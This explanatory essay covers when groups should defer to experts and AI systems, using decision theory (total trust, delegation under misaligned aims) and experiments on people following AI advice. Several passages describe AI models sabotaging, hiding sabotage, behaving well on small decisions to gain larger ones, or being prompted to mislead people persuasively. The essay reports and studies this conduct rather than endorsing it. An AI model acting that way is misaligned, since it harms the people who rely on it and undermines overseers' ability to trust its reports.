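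Mixing very different models can help. Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of five small models released for anyone to run. Adding these five to six strong models raised the group's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. Yet the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models made many more mistakes. On a harder set of questions, about which of two replies was safer, the larger group did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that committees of different models made different enough errors for voting to work.

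Sometimes it helps more to vary the information the models are given. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three programs that identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. All three use the same language model, but each receives different information about the speakers. Their majority verdict was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. If Cardiff Council asked three AI systems about its dam and gave them all the same inspection report, an error in the report could mislead all three. The council would learn more from their agreement if one worked from the report, another from the rainfall records and a third from measurements of the spillway.

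## Mathematical conditions for delegating beliefs and decisions

Once a group has chosen a source, it has to decide how closely to follow it. A council might adopt its engineer's probabilities as its own, let her make its decisions, or only consider her opinion. Philosophers who work with probability have tried to state exactly when each is reasonable. They have found that a group can have good reason to let an expert decide for it without fully adopting her probabilities. They have also found that, unless a group is sure two experts will always agree, it cannot defer fully to each of them and also average their probabilities when they disagree.

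### Reflection

The simplest rule is to adopt whatever probability the expert gives. If a forecaster says that there is a 70% chance of rain, you become 70% sure that it will rain. Philosophers often call this rule Reflection. If P stands for your probabilities and P′ for the expert's, the rule is

P(q | P′(q) = x) = x

In words, given that the expert's probability for a claim q is x, yours is x too.

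Reflection works for experts who are certain that they deserve to be followed, but many good experts are not. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and explain why Reflection fails for them. Suppose a council wants to follow the better of two engineers, Mair and Huw, but doesn't know which one that is. Mair is 70% sure that she is the better one, and Huw is 60% sure that he is, so he gives Mair a 40% chance. The council knows both opinions. Someone then tells it that the better engineer gives Mair a 70% chance of being the better one. Only Mair holds that opinion, so the council should now be certain that she is the better engineer, but under Reflection it should be only 70% sure.

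The same thing happens with any modest expert, because when you learn her opinion, you also learn something she wasn't sure of. A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion she would have if she learned that she was the expert. Mair would then be certain too, and the conflict would disappear.

However, New Reflection permits deference to people who are reliably wrong. Suppose each engineer is 80% sure that the other is better. A council that starts at 50-50 on which engineer is better can satisfy New Reflection, because the better engineer would correct herself if told that she was better. But if the council let her bet on its behalf about which of them was better, it would lose every time.

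### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference in terms of decisions. They propose that you defer to someone when, for any decision, you would rather let her make it for you, using her probabilities and your goals, than make it yourself. They then work out what your opinions must be like for you to have this preference.

Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the cost of next year's flood damage. Your estimate of it, E(X), is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The expert's estimate is E′(X). You totally trust the expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

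E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, whenever you learn that she expects X to be at least t, you also expect it to be at least t. It follows that whenever you learn that she expects at most t, you expect at most t as well. Your estimate must fall on the same side of each such threshold as the expert's, but it doesn't have to equal hers, so modesty is no longer a problem. When the council learns that the better engineer gives Mair at least a 70% chance of being better, it becomes certain that Mair is better, which meets the condition because 100% is at least 70%.

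Dorst and colleagues prove that, if an expert shares your values, you totally trust her exactly when you would let her make any decision for you. Half of the proof is short. Suppose you don't totally trust an engineer about a flood scheme. If you learned that she expected it to save at least £1 million, you would expect it to save only £800,000. Now suppose the choice is between the scheme and a certain saving of just under £1 million. She will choose the scheme whenever her estimate reaches £1 million, and in those cases you expect it to save nearly £200,000 less than the certain option. Otherwise she will take the certain saving, which you could have taken without her. So you would rather make this decision yourself. The other half of the proof is harder, and shows that if you would rather make some decision yourself, then on at least one question you don't totally trust her.

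The definition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which you trust an expert's probability for every claim but still shouldn't let her decide. A bet pays 29 in one situation, loses 3 in another and loses 13 in a third. You give these situations probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert has one of three sets of opinions, and you don't know which. With any of them she would expect a gain (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6), so she will take the bet. A group that has tested an AI system only on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't yet know whether to trust it with decisions that depend on amounts of money or numbers of patients.

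You totally trust an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when you expect it to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Doing better on one measure isn't enough, as shown by an example that Dorst and colleagues credit to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, adapted here to flood warnings. Suppose heavy rain leads to a flood 20% of the time. A warning system gives a 100% chance of flooding before every flood and 40% when no flood is coming. Its Brier score is 0.128, better than the 0.160 that a council would get by saying 20% every time.

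But suppose that lowering the lake in advance saves £70,000 if there is a flood and wastes £30,000 if there isn't. Lowering it is then worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above 30%. The system never gives a figure below 40%, so a council that delegated the decision to it would lower the lake every time and lose £10,000 on average. If the council instead used the warnings to make its own decision, and lowered the lake only when the system gave 100%, it would save £14,000 on average. A source with a good accuracy score can therefore be very useful to a group that knows how to interpret it, but still be a bad choice for making the group's decisions.

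### Delegating without copying

Conversely, an expert can be worth putting in charge even if you would correct their figures. *Local Trust*, an online essay that explains this theory, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice.

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
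| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before you hear the forecaster's prediction, you think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn that she is 75% sure, you should be only 70% sure, so you don't follow Reflection. But if you learn only that she is at least 75% sure, you should be 75% sure too, because she may have said 100%. The same holds for the other possible thresholds, so you totally trust her about rain.

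You should therefore let Alice take or refuse any bet on rain for you. Every such bet has a break-even point, the chance of rain at which it is just worth taking. She takes a bet only when her forecast is at or above that point, and total trust guarantees that your estimate of the chance of rain, given that she takes the bet, is also at or above it. When she refuses, your estimate is at or below it. So you expect her to do at least as well as you would by always taking the bet or always refusing it, your only options without a forecast.

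This is true even for bets where her overconfidence matters. Suppose a bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so it breaks even when the chance of rain is 72%. On your own, you would refuse it and get nothing. Alice takes it when she is 75% sure, which loses you $2 on average. But she also takes it when she is certain, and overall she earns you an average of $1.20. If she told you her forecast and let you decide, you would bet only when she was certain and earn an average of $1.87.

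If you know how to correct an expert's forecast, it is better to hear it and decide for yourself. Handing over the decision makes more sense when there are too many decisions to review, when they have to be made quickly, or when you know that the expert is better than you but not where she goes wrong. A council that has seen only a handful of an engineer's forecasts is probably in this last position.

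The example of Alice also shows that trust can be limited to one topic, since it gives you no reason to ask her about share prices. The theorem about decisions concerns experts whom you would trust about everything, and few human advisers are like that. For experts on one topic, Dorst and colleagues prove that if you would let someone make every decision that depends on the topic, you must totally trust her about it. They conjecture that the converse is also true. For taking or refusing a bet on a yes-or-no question, the argument about break-even points is enough.

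### Deferring to two experts at once

Groups often consult more than one expert, and this raises a new problem. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, and four attitudes towards them that all seem sensible:

- You aren't certain that Al and Bert will give the same forecast.
- If you learn only Al's forecast, you adopt it.
- If you learn only Bert's forecast, you adopt it.
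- If you learn both, you take a weighted average, with fixed weights that give each of them some say.

Gallow proves that nobody whose probabilities are consistent can have all four attitudes.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* explains the basic idea using an extreme forecast. If neither forecaster ever goes below 10% and Al says 10% today, Bert must have said 10% or more. If Bert sometimes says more on days when Al says 10%, the average of their forecasts on those days is sometimes above 10% and never below it, so your probability of rain when Al says 10% must be above 10%. But you were going to adopt Al's 10%. To avoid the contradiction, you have to be certain that Bert says 10% whenever Al does and, by the same argument, that Al says 10% whenever Bert does. The argument can then be repeated on the remaining days for the next lowest forecast,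 and so on, until you have to be certain that they always agree. Gallow's proof, which also covers infinitely many possible forecasts, shows that the expected squared difference between the forecasts must be zero.

Wroński and Gyenis (2024) show that the contradiction can arise even without fixed weights. If the forecasters have finitely many possible forecasts, it arises for any rule that always puts your answer strictly between theirs when they differ.

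Gallow suspects that we should give up deferring to each forecaster separately. In his example, Al and Bert each put the chance of rain at either 1/3 or 2/3, and you think all four combinations are equally likely. If you plan to average their forecasts, then on hearing only that Al said 1/3, you should be about 42% sure of rain, because Bert may have said 2/3. If you instead rank Al above Bert and always adopt Al's forecast when you have both, hearing only Bert's forecast would leave you at 50%, where you started.

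One way around this problem that Wroński and Gyenis examine is to defer to one of the experts only approximately. They describe two forecasters, Al and Bert, who disagree 4% of the time. You can average their forecasts when you hear both, adopt Al's exact forecast when you hear only his, and come within 0.2 percentage points of Bert's when you hear only his. This is close enough for any practical purpose, but only because the two so rarely disagree. A group that consults a second expert in case the first is wrong will want one who disagrees with the first more often.

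Another solution is to multiply the experts' odds instead of averaging. Wroński and Gyenis imagine a parent who wants to know whether a child has eaten a cookie containing peanut butter. One teacher remembers only the cookie's colour and the other only its shape. The parent can defer to both teachers this way. If one says 60% (3 to 2) and the other 70% (7 to 3), the result is 21 to 6, or about 78%. This is higher than either figure, as it should be when two people have different evidence for the same conclusion.

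Wroński and Gyenis object that multiplying odds doesn't always work. Suppose Al only ever says 70% or 80%, and Bert only ever says 60% or 90%. Whenever Al says 80%, multiplying his odds by Bert's gives a result above 80%, because both of Bert's possible forecasts are above 50%. So you can't adopt Al's 80% when you hear only his forecast, since you already know that hearing Bert's would raise your probability.

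This problem seems to come from the starting odds. Multiplying the two forecasters' odds is right if rain and no rain start out equally likely, but forecasters who never go below 60% presumably work somewhere rainy. If you think there is a 75% chance of rain before hearing either forecast, both forecasts already reflect this, and multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing the result by your starting odds of 3 to 1 corrects this. When Al says 80%, you end up at 67% if Bert says 60%, and at 92% if he says 90%. You can then defer to both men, provided that, once you know whether it rained, knowing one forecast wouldn't help you predict the other.

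They also try a richer theory that assigns probabilities to the experts' probabilities. On its own, the theory allows strange results, such as cases where two experts both say 80% but you should say 50%. They conclude that the theory needs a further condition connecting the experts.

No formula that uses only the experts' probabilities can work in general, because the right answer depends on the evidence behind them. Bradley's *Learning from Others* gives an example, adapted here to the dam. Anne has seen that a valve is stuck, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the lake is full. Bob has seen that the lake is full, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the valve is stuck. Each therefore thinks there is a 10% chance that both are true, so any average of their probabilities is also 10%. But anyone who knows what Anne and Bob have seen should be certain that both are true.

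Ideally, a group would decide in advance how likely a claim is given every possible combination of expert reports. Bradley points out that people cannot do this, especially once the experts also have opinions about one another. A council whose two engineers disagree can still ask each what evidence they used. If they used different rainfall records, giving both sets to one engineer may work better than averaging the two engineers' percentages.

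### When the delegate has other aims

So far, we have assumed that the expert decides according to your goals. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* to ask when people should delegate decisions to AI systems. They point out that we often delegate to people whose aims differ from ours, such as financial advisers who charge fees we would rather not pay. In their model, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its values match yours, and its reach, meaning the problems and options open to it.

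The first example is an AI system that shares your values. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, which you think are equally likely. You have to bet on one of them, and you win 1 if you are right and lose 1 if you are wrong, so your expected payoff from betting on your own is 0. If the state is *a*, the system gives *a* an 80% chance. Its expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from betting on *a* and −0.6 from betting on *b*, so it bets on *a*. If the state is *b*, it gives *b* a 90% chance. Its expected payoff is −0.8 from betting on *a* and 0.8 from betting on *b*, so it bets on *b*. Although the system is never certain, it wins in both cases, so delegating is worth 1 to you.

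Now suppose the system might have aims opposed to yours, in which case it always chooses the losing bet. If the probability that it shares your aims is q, delegating is worth q − (1 − q), so you should delegate if q is above 50%. But if a wrong bet loses 1,000 instead of 1, and you are free not to bet, you should delegate only if q is above 99.9%. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but the higher stakes require much more confidence in its aims.

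Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment. Whatever beliefs and values the system turned out to have, you would have to agree with its preferences between any two options once you learned what those beliefs and values were. Suppose instead that the system might have beliefs and values that would lead it to choose one option where you, knowing this, would choose another. Then we can construct a decision in which the two options have different results only if the system has those beliefs and values, and the same results otherwise. Delegating this decision could only harm you. The theorem assumes that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the decisions it might face are varied enough to include ones like this.

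Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, as another of their examples illustrates. A box contains a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8, each equally likely, and you can open it or leave it. An adviser has learned one amount that the box doesn't contain, but he also has a private interest. Whenever he opens the box, he is equally likely to gain an extra $4 or to lose $3, and you don't know which. The table shows what you would get on average, and also covers an adviser with no private interest and one with a small one.

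| Who decides | Your average result |
|---|---|
| You, always opening the box | $2.00 |
| An adviser with no private interest | $2.33 |
| An adviser who privately gains $4 or loses $3 by opening it | $1.92 |
| An adviser who privately gains or loses 50 cents by opening it | $2.33 |

The large private interest harms you slightly more than the adviser's information helps you, so you should decide for yourself. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different scoring method, although they add up the adviser's gains incorrectly.

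The small private interest costs you nothing. Depending on what he has learned, the adviser expects opening the box to gain you $5.50, gain you $1.50 or lose you $1. None of these is close enough to zero for 50 cents to change his decision. The same reasoning helps explain the theorem about delegating everything, because some possible decisions are so close that even the smallest difference in values would change the outcome. A group that delegates only one kind of decision can check how close those decisions usually are.

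### Access to other problems

An adviser can also be worth having because he can take on problems you can't. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, you and an adviser have the same beliefs and values, but you can reach only three boxes and he can reach five.

| Possible contents | Average | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
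| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Adviser only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Adviser only |

You would both leave the third box closed. If you are equally likely to face any box within reach, you will average $0.67 on your own, and the adviser will average $1.90 for you. So you should be willing to pay him up to $1.23 per decision, even though he wants a higher fee and you want a lower one. In an extreme case, it could make sense to delegate to someone who wanted to harm you, if the worst option available to him was better for you than the best one available to you.

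Greater reach can also leave people worse off, even if the system they delegate to shares their values perfectly. Herrmann and colleagues mention AI systems that could use sophisticated manipulation or enter high-stakes automated negotiations. Delegating to such a system might put people in harmful situations that would never have arisen otherwise. A group can reduce this danger by restricting what the system can do, but it will also lose some of the benefits.

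The simplest way to compare these cases is by your expected payoff, as above. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also counts missed opportunities as losses. Their score can penalise an adviser for turning down gambles that you would never have been offered, even if he earns you more overall.

### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, control over it in practice. According to Park's (2026) summary in *Behavioural feasible set*, they argued that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Cardiff Council kept the formal authority to choose a remedy for its dam, but if consultants draw up the options and estimate their costs, the consultants may have much of the real authority. Similarly, a hospital may require a doctor to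 approve every diagnosis a program makes, but if she has only thirty seconds for each one, the program's output will usually determine the diagnosis.

In the models above, you either decide or delegate. A group can also delegate without meaning to, by leaving itself no practical way to disagree. It then takes on the risks of delegation without having asked whether the source deserves total trust or shares its values.

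In 2002 Wouter Dessein argued that delegation is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. The box examples fit this, since the adviser was worth using only when his private interest was small. Herrmann and colleagues mainly criticize these older models for assuming that you know how the delegate's aims differ from yours, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

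In the box example, knowing the adviser's private stake is valuable because you can offset it. If you knew that he privately gained $4 by opening the box, you could charge him $4 each time he opened it. He would then have no reason to decide differently from you, and you would average $2.33 before counting his payments. If you don't know whether he gains $4 or loses $3, you can't set the right charge.

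Businesses that buy AI systems have a further problem, which Park calls stacked delegation. A business delegates judgement to a system whose values another company has already shaped through training. The business can change the system's instructions, and its employees can change their questions, but neither can change the training. In most other cases of delegation, the group can at least revise its delegate's incentives.

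Park tested four models on 20 business decisions and on ranking the interests of different groups. Two were versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, which trains a model to follow values such as safety and honesty. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly rigid or more so. The training also changed which groups' interests Llama favoured.

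These scenarios were invented, and rigidity is sometimes desirable. A system that drops a physical safety recommendation whenever a manager mentions competitive pressure would be dangerous. A business can also choose another supplier or run a model it can retrain. But Park's results suggest that choosing a supplier is partly a choice of values, and that a business should test a system on the trade-offs it cares about before relying on it.

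### What real groups and AI systems lack

All these models describe people and machines that have consistent probabilities and always choose what they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems rarely fit this description, since their preferences may be circular or depend on the context. Total trust compares your estimate with the expert's, so the expert needs to have one. If a language model gives a 70% chance of flooding under one wording of a question and 55% under another, it isn't clear which figure is its estimate. A group could fix the wording, or average the answers to several versions of the question, and then ask whether to trust that whole procedure.

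Herrmann and colleagues argue that their results are still informative. If delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment even when the delegate is consistent and easy to understand, it is unlikely to require less when the delegate is neither. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't support their more hopeful conclusion about limited delegation in the same way, because they calculated its benefits for consistent delegates and an inconsistent one might not provide them.

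Groups may not be consistent either. Suppose the council can drain the lake, raise the dam, or widen the spillway. A third of the councillors rank the plans in that order, another third rank them raise, widen, drain, and the rest rank them widen, drain, raise. A majority then prefers draining to raising, raising to widening, and widening to draining. No single set of probabilities and values would lead to these preferences, so it makes no sense to ask whether an AI system shares the council's values on this question. The councillors might also expect different things on learning the engineer's estimate, so that some totally trust her and others don't. They first need a procedure for settling whose view counts, such as a vote on a particular plan.

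The conditions also concern what you expect of the expert, not the expert's actual quality. A reply to a comment on *Local Trust* makes this explicit for an expert called Alice, whose actual record matters to the theory only through your opinion of it. Someone who wrongly believes that a quack makes excellent predictions can totally trust him and, given that belief, should let him decide. The theorem shows what follows from a group's trust, but the group still needs track records and other evidence to find out whether that trust is justified.

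You can get such evidence by delegating repeatedly and seeing what happens. Herrmann and colleagues describe a version of their model in which you choose each time whether to decide yourself or delegate, and learn from the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning method learned to make the best choice. They recommend this approach only for decisions that have low stakes or come up often, because one bad result could do too much harm when the stakes are high. The simulations assumed that the delegate's policy stayed the same, so the method would fail with a system that behaved well on small decisions in order to be given larger ones.

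Most of the calculations also treat delegation as final, although groups can often cancel a decision before it does much harm. Being able to cancel can greatly reduce how much alignment they need. In the bet where a wrong choice loses 1,000, you had to be 99.9% sure that the system shared your aims. If you could catch and cancel 99 out of every 100 losing bets without losing anything, 91% would be enough. But a system trying to make you lose would also try to hide it, so you couldn't assume you would catch sabotage as often as honest mistakes.

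## What experiments and surveys show about how people defer

Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice, mostly in experiments where someone answers a question, hears an adviser's opinion and may then change the answer. For decades, they usually found that people give advice too little weight, even when the adviser is as good as they are. In recent experiments, many people have accepted wrong answers from language models, sometimes on questions they could have got right alone. Differences between the experiments explain part of this contrast, and some of the deference was more sensible than it looks.

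### Measuring the weight of advice

In the standard experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. Suppose a councillor guesses that a new spillway will cost £2 million, an adviser says £5 million, and the councillor settles on £3 million. She has moved £1 million of the £3 million that separated them, so she gave the advice a weight of one third:

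weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, 1 means she adopted the adviser's figure, and 1/2 means she moved halfway from her own figure to the adviser's.

Studies have long found that people give their own opinion too much weight when they receive advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal, which found that people usually move about a third of the way towards the adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), how much people discount advice varies with what they already know, how uncertain they are, how expert the adviser seems and how much is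 at stake.

People lose little accuracy by discounting advice from someone who is no more accurate than they are. Suppose both people are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If each person's average squared error is 1, averaging the two estimates lowers it to 0.50. Moving only a third of the way toward the adviser's estimate lowers it to 0.56, which is almost nine tenths of the same improvement.

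When the adviser is a real expert, people with the same habit treat the expert as one more opinion and do much worse than if they deferred completely. If the expert's average squared error is 0.25, someone who moves a third of the way toward the advice ends up with an error of 0.47. Simply adopting the expert's figure gives 0.25, which is only slightly worse than the 0.20 they would get by giving the advice its ideal weight of 0.8.

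An average weight of a third can also result from very different behaviour. Everyone may move a third of the way towards the advice, or one person in three may adopt it fully while the other two ignore it. A public health agency would want to know which, because in the second case most people would not have changed their minds at all.

### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Two well-known studies had seemingly conflicting results about how people treat advice from machines. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model work, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In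 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Laypeople gave it more weight when they thought it came from the algorithm, a result the researchers called algorithm appreciation.

These results are compatible, because someone can prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it once they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst's participants turned away from a model after seeing it err, while Logg's mostly had no record of errors to judge by.

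Later reviews have not settled whether people favor advice from humans or from algorithms. A 2020 review by Ekaterina Jussupow and colleagues found that people's reactions depended on factors such as whether the algorithm only advised or also acted, how well it performed, and how expert the human alternative was. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes growing evidence that people use advice to the same extent whether it comes from a machine or a person. That evidence concerns averages, so aversion to algorithms in some situations could cancel out appreciation in others. The label "algorithm" probably matters less than what people have seen the adviser do.

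### Shaw and Nave on cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when an AI assistant is often wrong. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, five machines take five minutes to make five parts, and people must work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five minutes.

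Most participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Those with an assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

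| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant prepared to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant prepared to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Other researchers have found a similar gap. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants were right 67% of the time when a language model's answer was correct and 25% when it wasn't.

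The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Without an assistant, participants got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall. If the advice had no effect on puzzles where people didn't ask for help, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those where they did.

People may also not have been foolish to rely on the assistant. If half of its answers were right, people who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. Nobody had told them that the experimenters had tampered with it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, but they count anyone who consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, whether or not they had first thought about the answer and found it convincing.

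The effect on confidence is harder to excuse. People with the assistant were on average 77% sure of their answers, compared with 65% for those without it. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 26 points with the assistant and about 20 without it. People who received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. A preregistered experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also found that seeing AI advice increased people's confidence in themselves.

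In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They got fewer right, but Shaw and Nave found no clear evidence that the time limit changed how well people distinguished good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and were slightly more likely to follow correct advice.

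This is a real improvement, but it did not make bad advice less harmful. The same people also did much better on a puzzle without the assistant:

| Third experiment | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 42.4% right | 64.2% right |
| Assistant prepared to give the wrong answer | 30.7% right | 45.5% right |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

People who were trying harder were more often correct without an assistant, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy at least as much as it lowered the others'. The figures without an assistant come from only one puzzle per person, so the increase from 12 to 19 points may not be reliable. Shaw and Nave also introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which helped.

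### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Shaw and Nave didn't measure this, but Marcoccia and colleagues did, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose the questions because a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without an AI system to consult and 6% with one.

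The second design, with 812 people, also measured accuracy and confidence. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know."

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

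On these figures, someone playing for money would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without the AI system and about 38 cents with it. Payment made people consult the AI system slightly less, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. When Marcoccia and colleagues later reminded people of the money before every question, those with AI advice declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment, but those without AI advice declined 41% of the time. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do above many search results.

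Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and stronger models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on most of the same questions, so somebody used to those models could reasonably have expected a good answer. The fall in the share of correct answers, from 28% to 10%, is better evidence of a problem. If people had consulted the AI system only when they had no idea, they would have replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers and kept their right ones. Many people must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

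Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with egocentric discounting. But in the standard advice experiment, people commit to an estimate before they see the adviser's, whereas in the film and puzzle experiments they could ask for help before forming any opinion, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. This would explain at least part of the difference in results, and it supports asking doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the program's.

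### Whether people learn that an adviser is unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, first asked people to answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The participants, who were psychology students in at least the first three experiments, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. In most conditions the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

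Over the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students changed their answer. In the first two experiments, the student had been very unsure about this last question. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

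When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% gave in to a model that had always been right, 80% to one that had been right half the time, and 61% to one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Four wrong answers in a row made little difference because nobody had told the students the answers were wrong.

The third experiment was a harder test. This time, the model argued for the wrong answer to a last question that students had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation with the model or see only a message stating its answer.

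| Students who gave up a correct answer | Model always right before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that students distinguished a good adviser from a bad one without feedback. With feedback they clearly did, although about one in five still followed a model that had been wrong every time.

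The 67% of students who switched had good reason to. They had answered the first four questions very confidently but, by design, had got two of them wrong, while the model had got all four right. A student who compared the two records would trust the model over her own sense of certainty. Four correct answers from the model were enough to make most students abandon a correct answer they were almost sure of. Jones and colleagues' experiment therefore also illustrates how an AI system could earn trust on small decisions and abuse it on a larger one.

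Students had trouble telling whether the model was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them. When they had feedback in the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong model 5.7 out of 7 for having made errors and 5.9 for having been told to mislead them, although it had in fact been told to mislead them. The distinction matters to a group that delegates, because deception is a reason to withdraw trust altogether and an honest mistake may not be.

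These results help to reconcile Dietvorst's findings with Logg's. Students mostly trusted the model from the first conversation and lost trust when they saw that it was wrong, which resembles appreciation at first and aversion later. In a fourth experiment, with feedback, they followed language models more often than human advisers (83% to 65%), and a good record helped the models more than it helped the humans.

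The students' own knowledge gave them some protection. On questions where they felt sure of themselves, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, even in the first conversation, before it had a track record. On questions where they felt unsure, it was as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. People therefore seem least able to detect bad advice when they most need advice.

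Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and nothing important depended on the answers. People who use an assistant at work for a year will learn of some of its mistakes, but they may also stop checking its answers. Experiments that last minutes can't show which effect is stronger. Jones and colleagues also told the model to be as persuasive as possible, which isn't the aim of an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake.

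### Visible reasoning and stated confidence

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing users this reasoning invites them to defer. Their paper is theoretical and contains no new data.

According to Lack and colleagues, a program's written reasoning steps make it look like it is thinking a problem through, and so like something a person could hand a judgement to. But people don't defer to everyone who can think. Lack and colleagues think users defer when the program also seems superior to them, and machines already have a reputation for being precise and objective. Users may then assume that a system that does one task well will do others well too, for example that a program that detects pneumonia could diagnose any chest disease. Because the written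 steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should not present them as explanations and should limit their use where the stakes are high.

Some of the work they cite supports them. In one study, doctors saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that the model must be drawing on something they didn't know. This is the worst kind of preemption, because the doctors set aside good evidence, assuming the model had already taken it into account. In another study, explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice about skin conditions, but experienced doctors were better at resisting it.

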